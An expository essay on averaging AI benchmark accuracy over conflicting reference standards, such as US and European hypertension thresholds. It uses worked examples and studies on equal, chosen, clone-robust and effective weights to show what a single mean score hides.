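# Averaging AI accuracy scores across different reference standards: what equal weights assume and what a single number hides

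## How one system comes to have several accuracy scores

*New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the accuracy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in the usual way, as the proportion of correct outputs across the items of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. To compute that proportion, evaluators must first decide which outputs are correct. This is usually trivial in arithmetic, but often not in medicine, law, religion and ethics, because competent authorities give different answers. A system then has a separate accuracy score for each authority's answers.

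The term "reference standard" comes from medical testing. In *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) define it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition. They reserve "gold standard" for one that is free of error. In AI evaluation, a reference standard is a full set of answers that count as correct for a test, produced by one convention, one authority or one group of annotators (the people who label the data). Bossuyt and colleagues warn that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can differ because researchers define the reference standard differently, and they ask authors to justify their choice where alternatives exist. When no error-free standard is available, according to *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a study can establish only how well the test and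 the reference standard agree. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) makes the same point about AI benchmarks, whose scores measure a system and a reference together.

Suppose a test asks whether an adult whose blood pressure in the clinic is 135/85 mm Hg has hypertension. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) puts stage 1 hypertension at 130–139 for the upper figure or 80–89 for the lower, so the US answer is yes. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) defines hypertension as 140/90 or above and classes this reading as "elevated BP", so the European answer is no. A system's answer of "yes" would therefore be marked correct under the US standard and wrong under the European one.

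The threshold here is an evaluation convention, a rule that settles what counts as correct where competent people differ. Each convention yields a reference standard. A question is a shared item if it has the same answer under all the standards in use, and a contested item if its answer differs between at least two of them. A question about whether a reading of 150/95 is hypertension would be a shared item, since the answer is yes under both guidelines.

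More research probably wouldn't turn contested items into shared ones for clinical guidelines, because the guidelines are already based on largely the same evidence. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) compares guidelines on osteoporosis. The American one combines bone density with a fracture-risk tool of about ten variables, while the one for German-speaking countries uses bone density, gender, age and about fifty other variables. The paper attributes such differences partly to sociocultural factors, economic circumstances and subjective preference. In law, the variation is open and deliberate. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a work on multilingual testing, labels a question "region-conditional" if the same template could plausibly appear in several regions and have different correct answers because local rules differ. Questions about speed limits and voting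 eligibility qualify, but a question about a country's capital does not, because the answer is fixed once the country is specified.

Some apparent disagreements come only from faulty scoring. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) rewrote correct answers to DROP, a reading-comprehension test, using another valid spelling, date format or time format. The official exact-match score fell from 100.0% to 33.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from 36 to 92 points, but the defect is clear, and a scorer that accepts equivalent forms, such as "color" and "colour", removes it. No scorer can reconcile answers that contradict each other, such as "yes, hypertension" and "no, not hypertension", in this way.

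### The score table and the mean

Write a(s,c) for the accuracy of system s under reference standard c:

a(s,c) = (number of items on which the answer of s matches the answer of c) ÷ (number of items)

These accuracies fill a table with a row for each system and a column for each standard. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, publish such a table for six models and four schools of Islamic law, with an "Average" column at the end. To get from a row to a single number, an evaluator gives each standard a weight w(c), with no weight negative and all of them summing to one, and adds up the weighted scores:

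M(s) = Σ w(c) × a(s,c), summed over all standards c

With K standards and every weight set to 1/K, M(s) is the equal-weight mean, the plain average of the row.

An invented test of 100 questions illustrates this. Standards A and B give the same answer to 60 questions (the shared items) and different answers to the other 40 (the contested items). Each system gives one answer per question, and its answer to a contested item always matches either A or B. Every system gets 54 shared items right, so their scores differ only because of the contested items. System P matches A on all 40 contested items, system Q matches B on all 40, and system R matches each standard on 20.

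| System | Score under A | Score under B | Equal-weight mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 94 | 54 | 74 |
| Q | 54 | 94 | 74 |
| R | 74 | 74 | 74 |

A hospital that works by standard A would get 6 wrong answers in 100 from P and 46 from Q, even though P and Q have the same equal-weight mean. Unequal weights give them different means. With a weight of 0.7 on A, P scores 82, R scores 74 and Q scores 66, and with 0.7 on B the order reverses.

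A system's two scores can differ by at most the share of contested items, because shared items add the same amount to both. P reaches that limit, with a gap of 40 points. If only 5 items in 100 were contested, no system's scores could differ by more than 5 points, and the choice of weights would hardly matter. How much the average hides on a real test therefore depends first on how often the standards conflict.

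### Questions that name the standard and questions that do not

The blood-pressure question above doesn't specify whose definition of hypertension applies, but many tests do include that information. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built 731 patient cases from points where the US and International editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference work, differ. Each case has a US and an International reference answer. One patient is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The US edition recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. The International edition, which here follows UK guidance, recommends routinely offering one only when the risk is at least 10%, so she would not get it.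 The prompt includes the region, so a well-informed system can prescribe the statin only in the US version.

If each question in the invented test names the standard, a fourth system becomes possible. System S gives A's answer when the question names A and B's answer when it names B, so it gets all 40 contested items right under both standards and scores 94 under each. S dominates P, Q and R, meaning it does at least as well as each of them under every standard and better under at least one. When the questions name the standard, a low score under B is therefore a failure of knowledge or attention that better training could fix.

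The results of Bergamaschi and colleagues resemble a partial version of S. When they put the matching edition in the prompt, seven Gemini models averaged 82.4% on the US versions and 77.0% on the International ones. Those figures sum to 159. If the prompts had left out the region, a single answer could have satisfied only one of two conflicting references, and the sum could hardly have passed 100. Naming the region was not enough by itself, however. Without any guideline text the models scored 11.1 points lower on the International versions than on the US ones. (Every case in this set is contested by design, so the size of that gap is no guide to an ordinary mix of patients. NIST draws the relevant distinction, between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy over the wider population of similar questions.)

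Other tests leave the standard out on purpose. *MAPLE* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions written to have different correct answers in different countries. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" in twelve languages. They argue that naming the place would hide which country's answer a model gives by default. In languages other than English, the US answer appeared in about 50% of outputs, compared with the 26% expected from chance overlap with local answers. This kind of test measures defaults more than knowledge, because a model may give the American number even if it would give the local one when the country is named.

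When questions name no standard, S has to give one answer to each contested item. That answer is wrong under A or under B, so S's mean falls to 74, the same as the others.

Real systems can avoid the dilemma. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models about 60 topics, such as unemployment insurance, in English and Chinese without naming a country. A model could answer for one country, compare several, stay general or ask which country the user meant. Models told to give only one answer were more likely to choose a single country. Under that instruction, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts adopted a US framework, and 53.3% of the responses to Chinese prompts adopted a Chinese one. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the location or state the scope of their answer. This is surely right for users, but it makes grading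 awkward when each item has one expected answer. Mor-Lan and colleagues count an answer as present if it appears anywhere in the response, so a response that lists several countries' numbers can match several references. Under that rule, a system could score 94 under both A and B on an unnamed test by reporting both answers. The invented test excludes this by allowing one answer per question, as most multiple-choice tests do.

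### Averaging over standards and averaging over tasks

Averages over tasks are far more familiar, but they combine scores on different questions, whereas an average over standards combines different scores for the same answers. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a comparison of the software "harnesses" that run AI agents, averages over tasks and gives each benchmark equal weight. Its formula is the one above with tasks in place of standards, which makes the two kinds of average look more alike than they are.

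A system can improve on every task at once. Bergamaschi and colleagues also ran a main test of 3,200 cases, all marked by the US edition, in four categories: differential diagnosis, investigations, treatment and complications. Performance improved in all four when the models searched the web and merged four draft answers into one, so this is an improvement whatever weights a reader gives the categories. For the model Gemini 3 Flash, the overall share of acceptable answers rose from 74.8% to 79.7%.

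On contested items with no named standard, a gain under A is a loss under B. If P switches ten contested items from A's answer to B's, its scores move from 94 and 54 to 84 and 64, and its mean stays at 74. A system that gave a third answer, wrong under both standards, could gain under one without losing under the other, but the invented test has no such answers. P can therefore raise its mean only by getting more of the shared items right, and it has six left to gain. The highest possible mean on this test is 80, which is 100 minus half the share of contested items. Of the 26 points between P's mean and 100, 20 are unattainable.

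When the questions name the standard, a model can score higher under one standard without having to score lower under another. In the regional cases, web search raised the models' International scores by 4.2 points on average and lowered their US scores by only 0.4 points.

### Four positions

An evaluator with a full score table still has to decide what to publish. One option is to keep the equal-weight mean. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for its quality metrics, arguing that no evidence favours any metric over the others. Another option is to choose the weights openly and defend them. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants, sets its weights after discussion with clinicians and acknowledges that they "encode value judgments about relative importance".

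Evaluators who distrust weighted sums can combine the scores in other ways. They might publish each system's lowest score under any standard, which is 54 for P and Q and 74 for R. Or they might take a geometric mean, as *When Agents Fail* does across models, where a single zero makes the whole index zero. Evaluators can also report the score under every standard and leave any combining to the reader. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) does this with eight dimensions of performance, because one aggregate could hide that a system scores well on capability but poorly on safety, and it prescribes no default weights. All of these works combine metrics, tasks, models or dimensions rather than reference standards, so their reasons may not fully apply here.

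Much of the dispute depends on two questions of fact. One is whether changing the reference standard changes scores and rankings on real tests, or whether contested items are too few to matter. The other is how much systems with the same average differ in their scores on each standard, and so whether evaluators in practice encounter pairs like P and Q or mostly systems like R.

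## The case for the equal-weight mean

Unequal weights need a justification, and an evaluator often has none. A company that tests a medical chatbot, for example, has no special authority to decide whether the American or the European definition of hypertension is better. Under the principle of insufficient reason, a rule of probability theory, people who know of no reason to favour one alternative should treat them all as equally likely, which leads to equal weights. Equal weights also look impartial, since no standard's supporters can complain that theirs counted for less.

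Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a public dispute that equal weights helped to settle. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, which they considered better at stopping an attacker. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it caused far worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping effectiveness, probability of serious injury and probability of harm to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each factor mattered, so the researchers weighted the three equally. The bullet with the best overall score stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

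Equal weighting is hard to fault as a way of reaching agreement, but it was less neutral here than it looks. Serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost the same measure, so weighting the three measures equally gave harm about two-thirds of the total weight. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, reanalysed the choice of bullet using only stopping effectiveness and severity of injury. Only three of the 80 bullets could rank first, whatever the weights, and equal weights select the compromise among them. For someone who puts a weight of 0.7 on stopping effectiveness, that compromise has 65% of the value of the best available bullet.

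Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, criticises a similar habit in comparisons of classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Researchers who don't know whether a false alarm is more serious than a missed case commonly assume that the two are equally serious. Hand calls equality "but one choice, and an arbitrary one at that", and suspects that it is rarely appropriate. The same objection applies to weighting reference standards equally, because not knowing the right weights is no evidence that they are equal. An evaluator usually knows something that bears on the weights, such as the countries where a product is sold.

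### A user picked at random

The equal-weight mean also has a concrete interpretation. Suppose a developer will release one system to users who each work by one of K standards, with equal numbers of users under each, and all users ask the same mix of questions. A random user works by any given standard with probability 1/K, so the mean is the chance that a random question from that user gets an answer that is right by the user's own standard. If 1,000 users under standard A and 1,000 under B each ask system P one question from the invented test, P will give about 940 + 540 = 1,480 right answers. System R will give about 740 + 740, the same total. A developer who wants as many right answers as possible, and doesn't mind which users get them, has no reason to prefer either system.

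This is probably the best of the arguments from fairness, because its assumptions are easy to check. It supports weighting each standard by its share of users, so if 70% of users work by A, A gets a weight of 0.7. Equal weights follow only when the shares are equal, which they usually aren't.

The equal-weight mean also suits the developer better than the user, because it doesn't help a hospital choose between systems. Each hospital knows which standard it works by, and none gets P's mean accuracy of 74%. If hospitals can choose between P and Q, hospitals that use standard A will choose P, those that use B will choose Q, and all of them will get 94% accuracy.

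### Weights that nobody can adjust

An evaluator who is free to choose the weights can often choose the winner. In the invented test, giving A more weight puts P first and giving B more weight puts Q first, and the evaluator could easily find a respectable reason for either. A general expectation that evaluators use equal weights rules out both choices.

Weights can produce a misleading result even when nobody intends one. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (Lau, 2026) examines how economists combine several outcomes into one index. Between 2020 and 2024, 33 articles in five leading economics journals put the outcomes on a common scale and gave them equal weights. Another 30 used principal component analysis, which derives the weights from how the outcomes vary together. One study of cash transfers in Ghana used this method to combine six measures of social distancing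 during the COVID-19 pandemic. The effect on the index was positive and significant at the 1% level, although none of the six separate effects was. Lau traces this partly to the measure on which the transfers had their largest negative effect. That measure had the most negative weight, so a decline in it raised the index. When Lau instead chose non-negative weights, the estimated effect shrank and was no longer significant even at the 10% level.

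Equal weights rule out this sort of accident, but so would any other non-negative weights that the evaluator published before seeing the scores. Either way, the protection is incomplete, because the evaluator still chooses which standards to include, and leaving one out gives it a weight of zero.

### Why equal weights predict well

A different defence of equal weights comes from psychology, where researchers compared them with weights fitted to data. Dawes brings together five studies of predicting an outcome from several measurements. In one, the task was to predict the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten variables, such as test scores and college grades. In another, 29 clinical psychologists used personality-test profiles to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic.

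Each study allowed a comparison between human judges and weighted sums of the same measurements. For the random weights, Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, fixed only the direction of each measurement, so that a higher value always counted in favour of the outcome, and drew the sizes of the weights at random 10,000 times per study. They obtained the fitted weights by regression, which finds the weights that best match known outcomes, and tested them on cases not used in the fitting. The figures are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 would be perfect.

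| Outcome to predict | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Optimal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades, Illinois students as judges | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, Oregon students as judges | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | none given | .97 |

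Equal weights beat the judges in all five studies and beat the fitted weights in three of the four that allow a comparison. The exception is the study with 861 patients, which had far more data for fitting the weights.

Part of the explanation is that weighted sums of the same measurements tend to resemble each other. If two measurements X and Y are on a common scale and have a correlation of r, then the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of (4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r), even though they reverse the weights. This is .80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, as Dawes notes, and .93 when r is .5. Large changes in the weights therefore make little difference to the ranking, which statisticians call the flat maximum effect.

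The other reason is that fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample used to estimate them. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 observations per measurement before it predicts new cases better than equal weights do. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, a 2019 review, describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased because they ignore real differences in importance, but they don't change from sample to sample.

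Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, went further, arguing that equal weights lose little even when the true weights are known. His theorem considers k unrelated measurements whose true weights are spread evenly between .25 and .75. If an analyst replaces all the weights with .5, Wainer put the expected loss at less than k/96 of the variance in the outcome, or about 1% per measurement. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, point out errors in his estimate. The average squared distance from .5 over that interval is 1/48, so the loss is about 2% per measurement, which is still small. However, according to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, Pruzek and Frederick replied in 1978 that equal weighting helps only in very limited situations.

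Wainer attaches two conditions to the result. A higher value on each measurement must predict a better outcome, and the measurements must correlate positively with one another. Accuracy scores meet the first, since higher accuracy under a standard is better for anyone who uses that standard. Whether they meet the second depends on the contested items.

The comparison with fitted weights may not be relevant here. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, a 2026 paper, limits the advantage of equal weights to cases where the error in estimating the weights exceeds the true differences in importance. An evaluator who weights standards by their share of users can estimate those weights fairly easily. If 70 of 100 randomly sampled users work by standard A, the standard error of that share is under 5 percentage points, whereas an equal weight of 0.5 would be off by about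 20.

### What contested items do to the defence

In the invented test, let h be the number of shared items a system gets right and x the number of contested items on which it matches A. Its score under A is h + x, and its score under B is h + 40 − x. Across a set of systems, the covariance of the two scores, which has the same sign as their correlation, works out as

covariance = variance of h − variance of x

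The scores correlate positively only if systems differ more in how many shared items they get right than in which standard they follow on the contested ones.

Where that holds, the statistical defence works. Suppose three systems get 58, 50 and 40 shared items right and match A on 22, 20 and 18 contested items. They score 80, 70 and 58 under A and 76, 70 and 62 under B, so every set of weights ranks them in the same order. By contrast, P, Q and R differ only on the contested items, so their scores under A and B have a correlation of −1. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which nearly agreed when r was positive, then also have a correlation of −1 and rank the systems in opposite orders.

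The equal-weight mean of the two scores is h + 20, which doesn't depend on x. A defender can fairly say that the mean therefore measures performance only on the questions where the standards agree. But an evaluator who wants that measure could score those questions alone, and readers would then know what the number meant. With three standards, the mean isn't neutral on contested questions, because when two standards agree against the third, the majority's answer earns more credit.

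Research on decisions suggests that negative correlations are common when the choice is difficult. McClelland accepts the mathematics of the equal-weights argument but objects to extending it from prediction to choice. A chooser can discard every dominated option, and among the rest, doing better on one attribute usually means doing worse on another. Stillwell and Edwards, who call positive correlation "the heart of the matter", illustrate this with eight imaginary cars scored at random on four attributes. Every pair of attributes correlates positively across the eight cars, but when the four dominated cars are removed, the correlation between the second and third attributes falls from .06 to −.89. For a buyer whose true weights are .4, .4, .1 and .1, using equal weights now leads to the wrong car, which has 17.3% less value than the best one.

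In *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, Newman (1976) used an automobile club's ratings of 24 cars on eleven attributes, some of them negatively correlated, and found that a different car came first under each of three weighting schemes. McClelland reports that, under the club's own weights, the car that came first under equal weights scored 59 points and the club's choice scored 68.

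These losses assume that the buyer has true weights. A hospital does, because it works by a single standard and gives that standard a weight of 1. A developer with users under every standard has more balanced weights, so it loses less by using equal ones. The mean also suits AI systems better than cars, because a much better system may get so many more shared items right that it scores higher than the others under every standard, and then the weights don't affect which system comes first. They matter when systems have similar ability, which is when people most need help choosing.

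### Disagreement as error

In another version of the statistical case, the standards are imperfect copies of a single truth. Each set of answers contains mistakes because annotators misread questions and experts make errors, and averaging the scores over several sets should reduce the effect of those mistakes.

Take yes/no items, and suppose that a fraction e of the answers in a standard are wrong, independently of which items the system gets wrong. A system with true accuracy p matches the standard when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is

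p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With 10% label error, a system with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better system stays ahead, as it does at any error rate below one half. If the standards have different error rates, the mean score follows the same formula with the average error rate in place of e.

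Averaging helps most when systems are close. If two systems differ on just one item, a standard with 10% label error ranks them wrongly 10% of the time. The mean of three such standards with independent errors ranks them wrongly only when at least two mislabel the item, which happens 2.8% of the time.

The argument assumes that the standards' mistakes are independent of the systems being scored, and they may not be. Suppose a standard has wrong answers to 10 items in 100. The stronger system gets 90 items right, including those ten, so it matches the standard on 80. If the weaker system gets 80 items right and gives the same wrong answers as the standard on those ten, it matches on 90 and scores higher. Averaging wouldn't correct this if the other standards contained the same mistakes, which could happen if the annotators and the developers of the weaker system had relied on the same faulty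 textbook.

Error in the standards does not always favour equal weights, either. Suppose two systems again differ on one item, and one standard is wrong 5% of the time and the other 30%. The better standard alone ranks the systems correctly 95% of the time. The equal-weight mean of the two, with ties settled by a coin toss, is right only 82.5% of the time. The noise defence supports equal weights if the standards are about equally reliable, and otherwise more weight for the better ones.

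*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each human annotator gives each rating to AI outputs at each true level of quality, which separates strict annotators from lenient or careless ones. It then gives each output partial credit according to how likely it is to be correct, whereas a majority vote would force a yes or a no. The paper describes disagreement as "not noise to suppress, but signal to model". Its model still assumes that every output has one true level of quality, so it uses disagreement to estimate how reliable the annotators are and cannot represent two annotators who differ and are both right.

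### Disagreement as information

A growing literature holds that annotators often disagree without any of them being wrong. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) call modelling and evaluation that take this view "perspectivist". *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement: poor annotation (including unclear instructions, missing context and careless work), ambiguity in the text, and differences in perspective, which social and demographic background can influence. Only poor annotation fits the noise defence well. If a comment is offensive to one group of readers and harmless to another, the average of their labels isn't a better estimate of what either group believes.

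The argument that averaging cancels out noise clearly doesn't apply to the hypertension guidelines. Neither committee was trying to match the other's threshold, and averaging over more guidelines would not get closer to a true definition. The schools of Islamic law are a harder case, because a believer may hold that there is a single right answer and that the schools are fallible attempts to find it. Even so, a user who follows one school wants that school's ruling, and the average over all four schools doesn't measure how often the system gives it.

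An evaluator can use the score table to partly test the noise defence, which assumes that the standards differ only through independent errors. If that is true, and each standard is right more often than not, the system with the higher true accuracy has the higher expected score under every standard. Errors may lower scores more under some standards than others, but the expected ranking stays the same. So if system P beats system Q under standard A and loses to it under standard B, both by margins too large to be chance, independent errors cannot explain the reversal. Either the standards' errors are correlated with the systems' errors, or the standards define the correct answers differently.

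### Choosing a model by its mean

Many engineers would reply that this matters little in practice, because they need one good model by a deadline and the model with the highest mean is usually a good one. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper about claims that a model is "state of the art", agrees that mean scores help to identify good models and that picking the top one is reasonable for many applications. But he denies that a higher mean justifies a claim of general superiority. His example is someone who picks a model for chemistry tutoring by its overall score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and then finds that it is weak at chemistry. He argues that if users need only average performance, authors should say explicitly that this is what they are reporting.

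Oh supports this by comparing pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards. For each pair, he checked whether the model with the better mean led by a meaningful margin relative to the variation between tasks, whether it won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it would keep its lead if up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a time-series forecasting leaderboard. His thresholds are lenient, but a pair had to meet all three to pass.

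These leaderboards average over tasks, and the engineers' reply is weaker for an average over standards. Someone who uses a model for many kinds of work will have an experience that an average over tasks partly reflects, but a clinic that follows one guideline meets only one standard. The reply works best for a company that must use a single model to serve roughly equal numbers of users under each standard, which is the situation of the user picked at random.

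## The case for choosing the weights openly

Any weighted average determines how many points under one standard make up for a point lost under another. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, make this point about composite indicators, which combine several measures of a country or a university into one score. If A has the weight w(A) and B has the weight w(B), a system that loses one point under A must gain w(A) ÷ w(B) points under B to keep the same average. With equal weights, it must gain one point. With 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, the weights that turned the three-way tie at 74 into 82 for P, 74 for R and 66 for Q, it must gain 2.33 points.

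An evaluator who publishes an average has to choose how much an error under one reference standard counts relative to an error under another. Counting them equally may be a good choice. But if a wrong answer under standard A usually leads to an unnecessary blood test and a wrong answer under standard B to a missed diagnosis, few people would accept equal weights once they saw them written down. The main argument for choosing the weights openly is that the evaluator should state them and give a reason for them.

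### What to count equally

Equal weighting can also mean different things, depending on what the evaluator treats equally. Suppose 8 million people live under standard A and 2 million under standard B, and a wrong answer does six times as much harm under B. A product has 4,000 users under A, who each ask nine questions a month, and 6,000 under B, who each ask four, so it gets 36,000 questions a month under A and 24,000 under B. Each row of this table gives equal weight to a different thing, using the three systems from the invented test.

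| Equal weight for each | Weight on A | P | R | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.5 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Person living under a standard | 0.8 | 86 | 74 | 62 |
| User of the product | 0.4 | 70 | 74 | 78 |
| Question asked | 0.6 | 78 | 74 | 70 |
| Unit of harm at stake | 0.2 | 62 | 74 | 86 |

The right row depends on the purpose. A developer who wants as few wrong answers as possible should weight each standard by the number of questions that fall under it, and one who wants to minimize harm should multiply that number by the harm a wrong answer would do. A health ministry that doesn't yet know who will use the product might weight each standard by the number of people who live under it. Giving every standard equal weight is harder to justify, because the people who benefit from correct answers are users. Equal weights do protect small groups, much as the US Senate gives Wyoming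 as many seats as California. An evaluator could defend them on that ground, but would have to make that political argument.

Some benchmarks for AI agents already use unequal weights. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one, OmegaUse-OfficeVal, that weights each task by the time a person took to do it or by an estimate of its price. Weights based on time and price can differ a lot, since an hour of a lawyer's work costs more than an hour of a clerk's. Another benchmark, PRBench, gives each criterion an integer weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights lowering the score for undesirable content. *Work Agents* recommends that evaluators who use weights state where the weights came from, at which level they apply and how the scores were put on a common scale.

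### When the list contains copies

The equal-weight mean also depends on which standards are on the list. Suppose an evaluator adds a third standard, A′, that gives the same answer as A to every question. With equal thirds, P scores 80.7, R scores 74 and Q scores 67.3, because A's answers have two-thirds of the weight. An evaluator who favored P could widen its lead by adding more copies of A.

A standard that partly copies another is harder to spot than an exact copy. The International edition of *BMJ Best Practice* follows UK guidance on when to offer a statin, so an evaluator who listed the edition and the UK guidance as two standards would count that rule twice.

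Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose a way to calculate weights that copies cannot distort. Their proposal, which first appeared in 2025, is about the tasks in a benchmark, but the mathematics applies to any objects with a measure of distance between them. They want a weighting rule to have these properties:

- Positivity: every object gets some weight.
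- Symmetry: objects in interchangeable positions get equal weights.
- Clone fairness: objects that are almost identical get almost equal weights.
- Continuity: moving the objects slightly changes their weights only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near copy of an object barely affects the weights of objects beyond a certain distance from it.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that the other properties conflict with a natural further requirement, that a group of near copies should together get the weight one of them would have had alone. With one isolated object and a tight cluster of three, this requirement gives the cluster half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each of them 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count almost as one, so they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. This holds however close together the three are,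 so nearly identical objects can have very different weights, which violates clone fairness.

Their rule works like a local vote. Each object is at the center of a ball of the same fixed radius. Every point inside at least one ball carries one vote, split equally among the objects whose balls contain it, and an object's weight is its share of all the votes. For example, if standard A is at 0 on a line and B is at 5, with a radius of 1, their intervals don't overlap, so each gets half the weight. Adding an exact copy of A, called A′, splits A's votes, so A and A′ get 25% each, B gets 50%, and the three systems tie at 74 again. If A′ is 0.2 away from A, then A and A′ get 26.2% each and B gets 47.6%. P would then score 75.0 and Q 73.0, assuming their scores under A′ are the same as under A.

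The method requires the evaluator to supply the distance, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer treat as a separate problem, and to choose the radius, which matters because objects more than two radii apart share no weight. Their proof covers only Euclidean spaces, where distance has its ordinary geometric meaning. This isn't a serious obstacle for standards that answer yes/no questions, because the square root of the number of questions on which two standards differ is a Euclidean distance. Exact calculation can require up to 2ⁿ regions for n objects, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate the weights by random sampling. This limit matters much more for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks than for a list of five standards.

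A more basic problem is that a copy sometimes deserves its weight. If a country adopts A's guideline word for word, A's rules now apply to its patients, and an evaluator who counts users should include them. Clone-robust weights would leave those patients out, so the method suits an evaluator who wants to count distinct bodies of opinion rather than people.

Duplication doesn't always change the ranking much. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how language models use tools in financial tasks, takes the plain average of nine metrics. Six of them are judged by language models and together have 67% of the weight. When the researchers split the weight equally between those six and the other three, the new ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.974 with the old one (1 would mean an identical order), and the top five models were the same. These metrics mostly rank the models in a similar order, but scores under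 rival standards may not.

### How much a standard influences the ranking

Giving a standard half the weight doesn't give it half the influence over which system comes first. Influence also depends on how widely the systems' scores vary under that standard. If all systems score about the same under B, B can hardly affect their order. A standard's effective weight, an idea that Paruolo and colleagues trace to work on psychological testing in the 1960s, takes this into account:

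effective weight of c = covariance of w(c) × a(s,c) with M(s) ÷ variance of M(s)

The covariance and variance are calculated across systems, and the standards' effective weights sum to one. Here are three more systems on the invented test, which has 60 shared and 40 contested items.

| System | Shared items right | Contested items matching A | Score under A | Score under B | Equal-weight mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
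| T | 58 | 32 | 90 | 66 | 78 |
| U | 50 | 22 | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| V | 42 | 12 | 54 | 70 | 62 |

The scores under A span 36 points and those under B only 4. The mean ranks the systems in the same order as A and the reverse order of B. A's effective weight is the covariance of half its score with the mean, 48, divided by the variance of the mean, 42.7, which gives 1.125. B's effective weight is −0.125, although both were assigned a weight of 0.5.

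On this test, the variance of the scores under A minus the variance under B equals four times the covariance between the number of shared items a system gets right and the number of contested items on which it matches A. A therefore has more influence than B whenever systems that do better on the shared items also tend to match A on the contested ones. This could easily happen if A is the standard that appears most often in training data and stronger models have learned it more thoroughly.

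Paruolo and colleagues use a different measure, partly because effective weights can be negative. Their "main effect" is the share of the variance in the final score that would disappear, on average, if one component were held fixed. They illustrate it with a dean who gives publications, teaching and administrative work equal weights. If the three are unrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the final score and the others for 1/9 each. (The 2011 version of the paper mistakenly gives 1/63 for each of the others.) Equalising the variances doesn't fully solve the problem, because correlated components reinforce each other, much as copies do. If teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7, the main effect of teaching is 66% and that of publications is 23%.

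They also compared the stated weights and the main effects in six published indices. The 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, gave its four components weights from 11% to 33%. The main effects were all between 78% and 84%, so the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the 2008 university ranking by *Times Higher Education*, the ratio of staff to students had a weight of 20% but only 9% of the total influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave two components equal weights, but one accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in the final score and the other for less than a tenth. For four of the five indices they examined further, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the importance that the stated weights implied.

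### Whether standards should have equal influence

One correction is to divide the scores under each standard by their standard deviation, so that all standards have the same variance. For T, U and V, this amounts to a weight of 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, and all three systems tie at 68.4. A difference of 2 points under B then cancels a difference of 18 points under A. On a test of 100 questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the differences under B, which now get most of the weight, may be due to chance.

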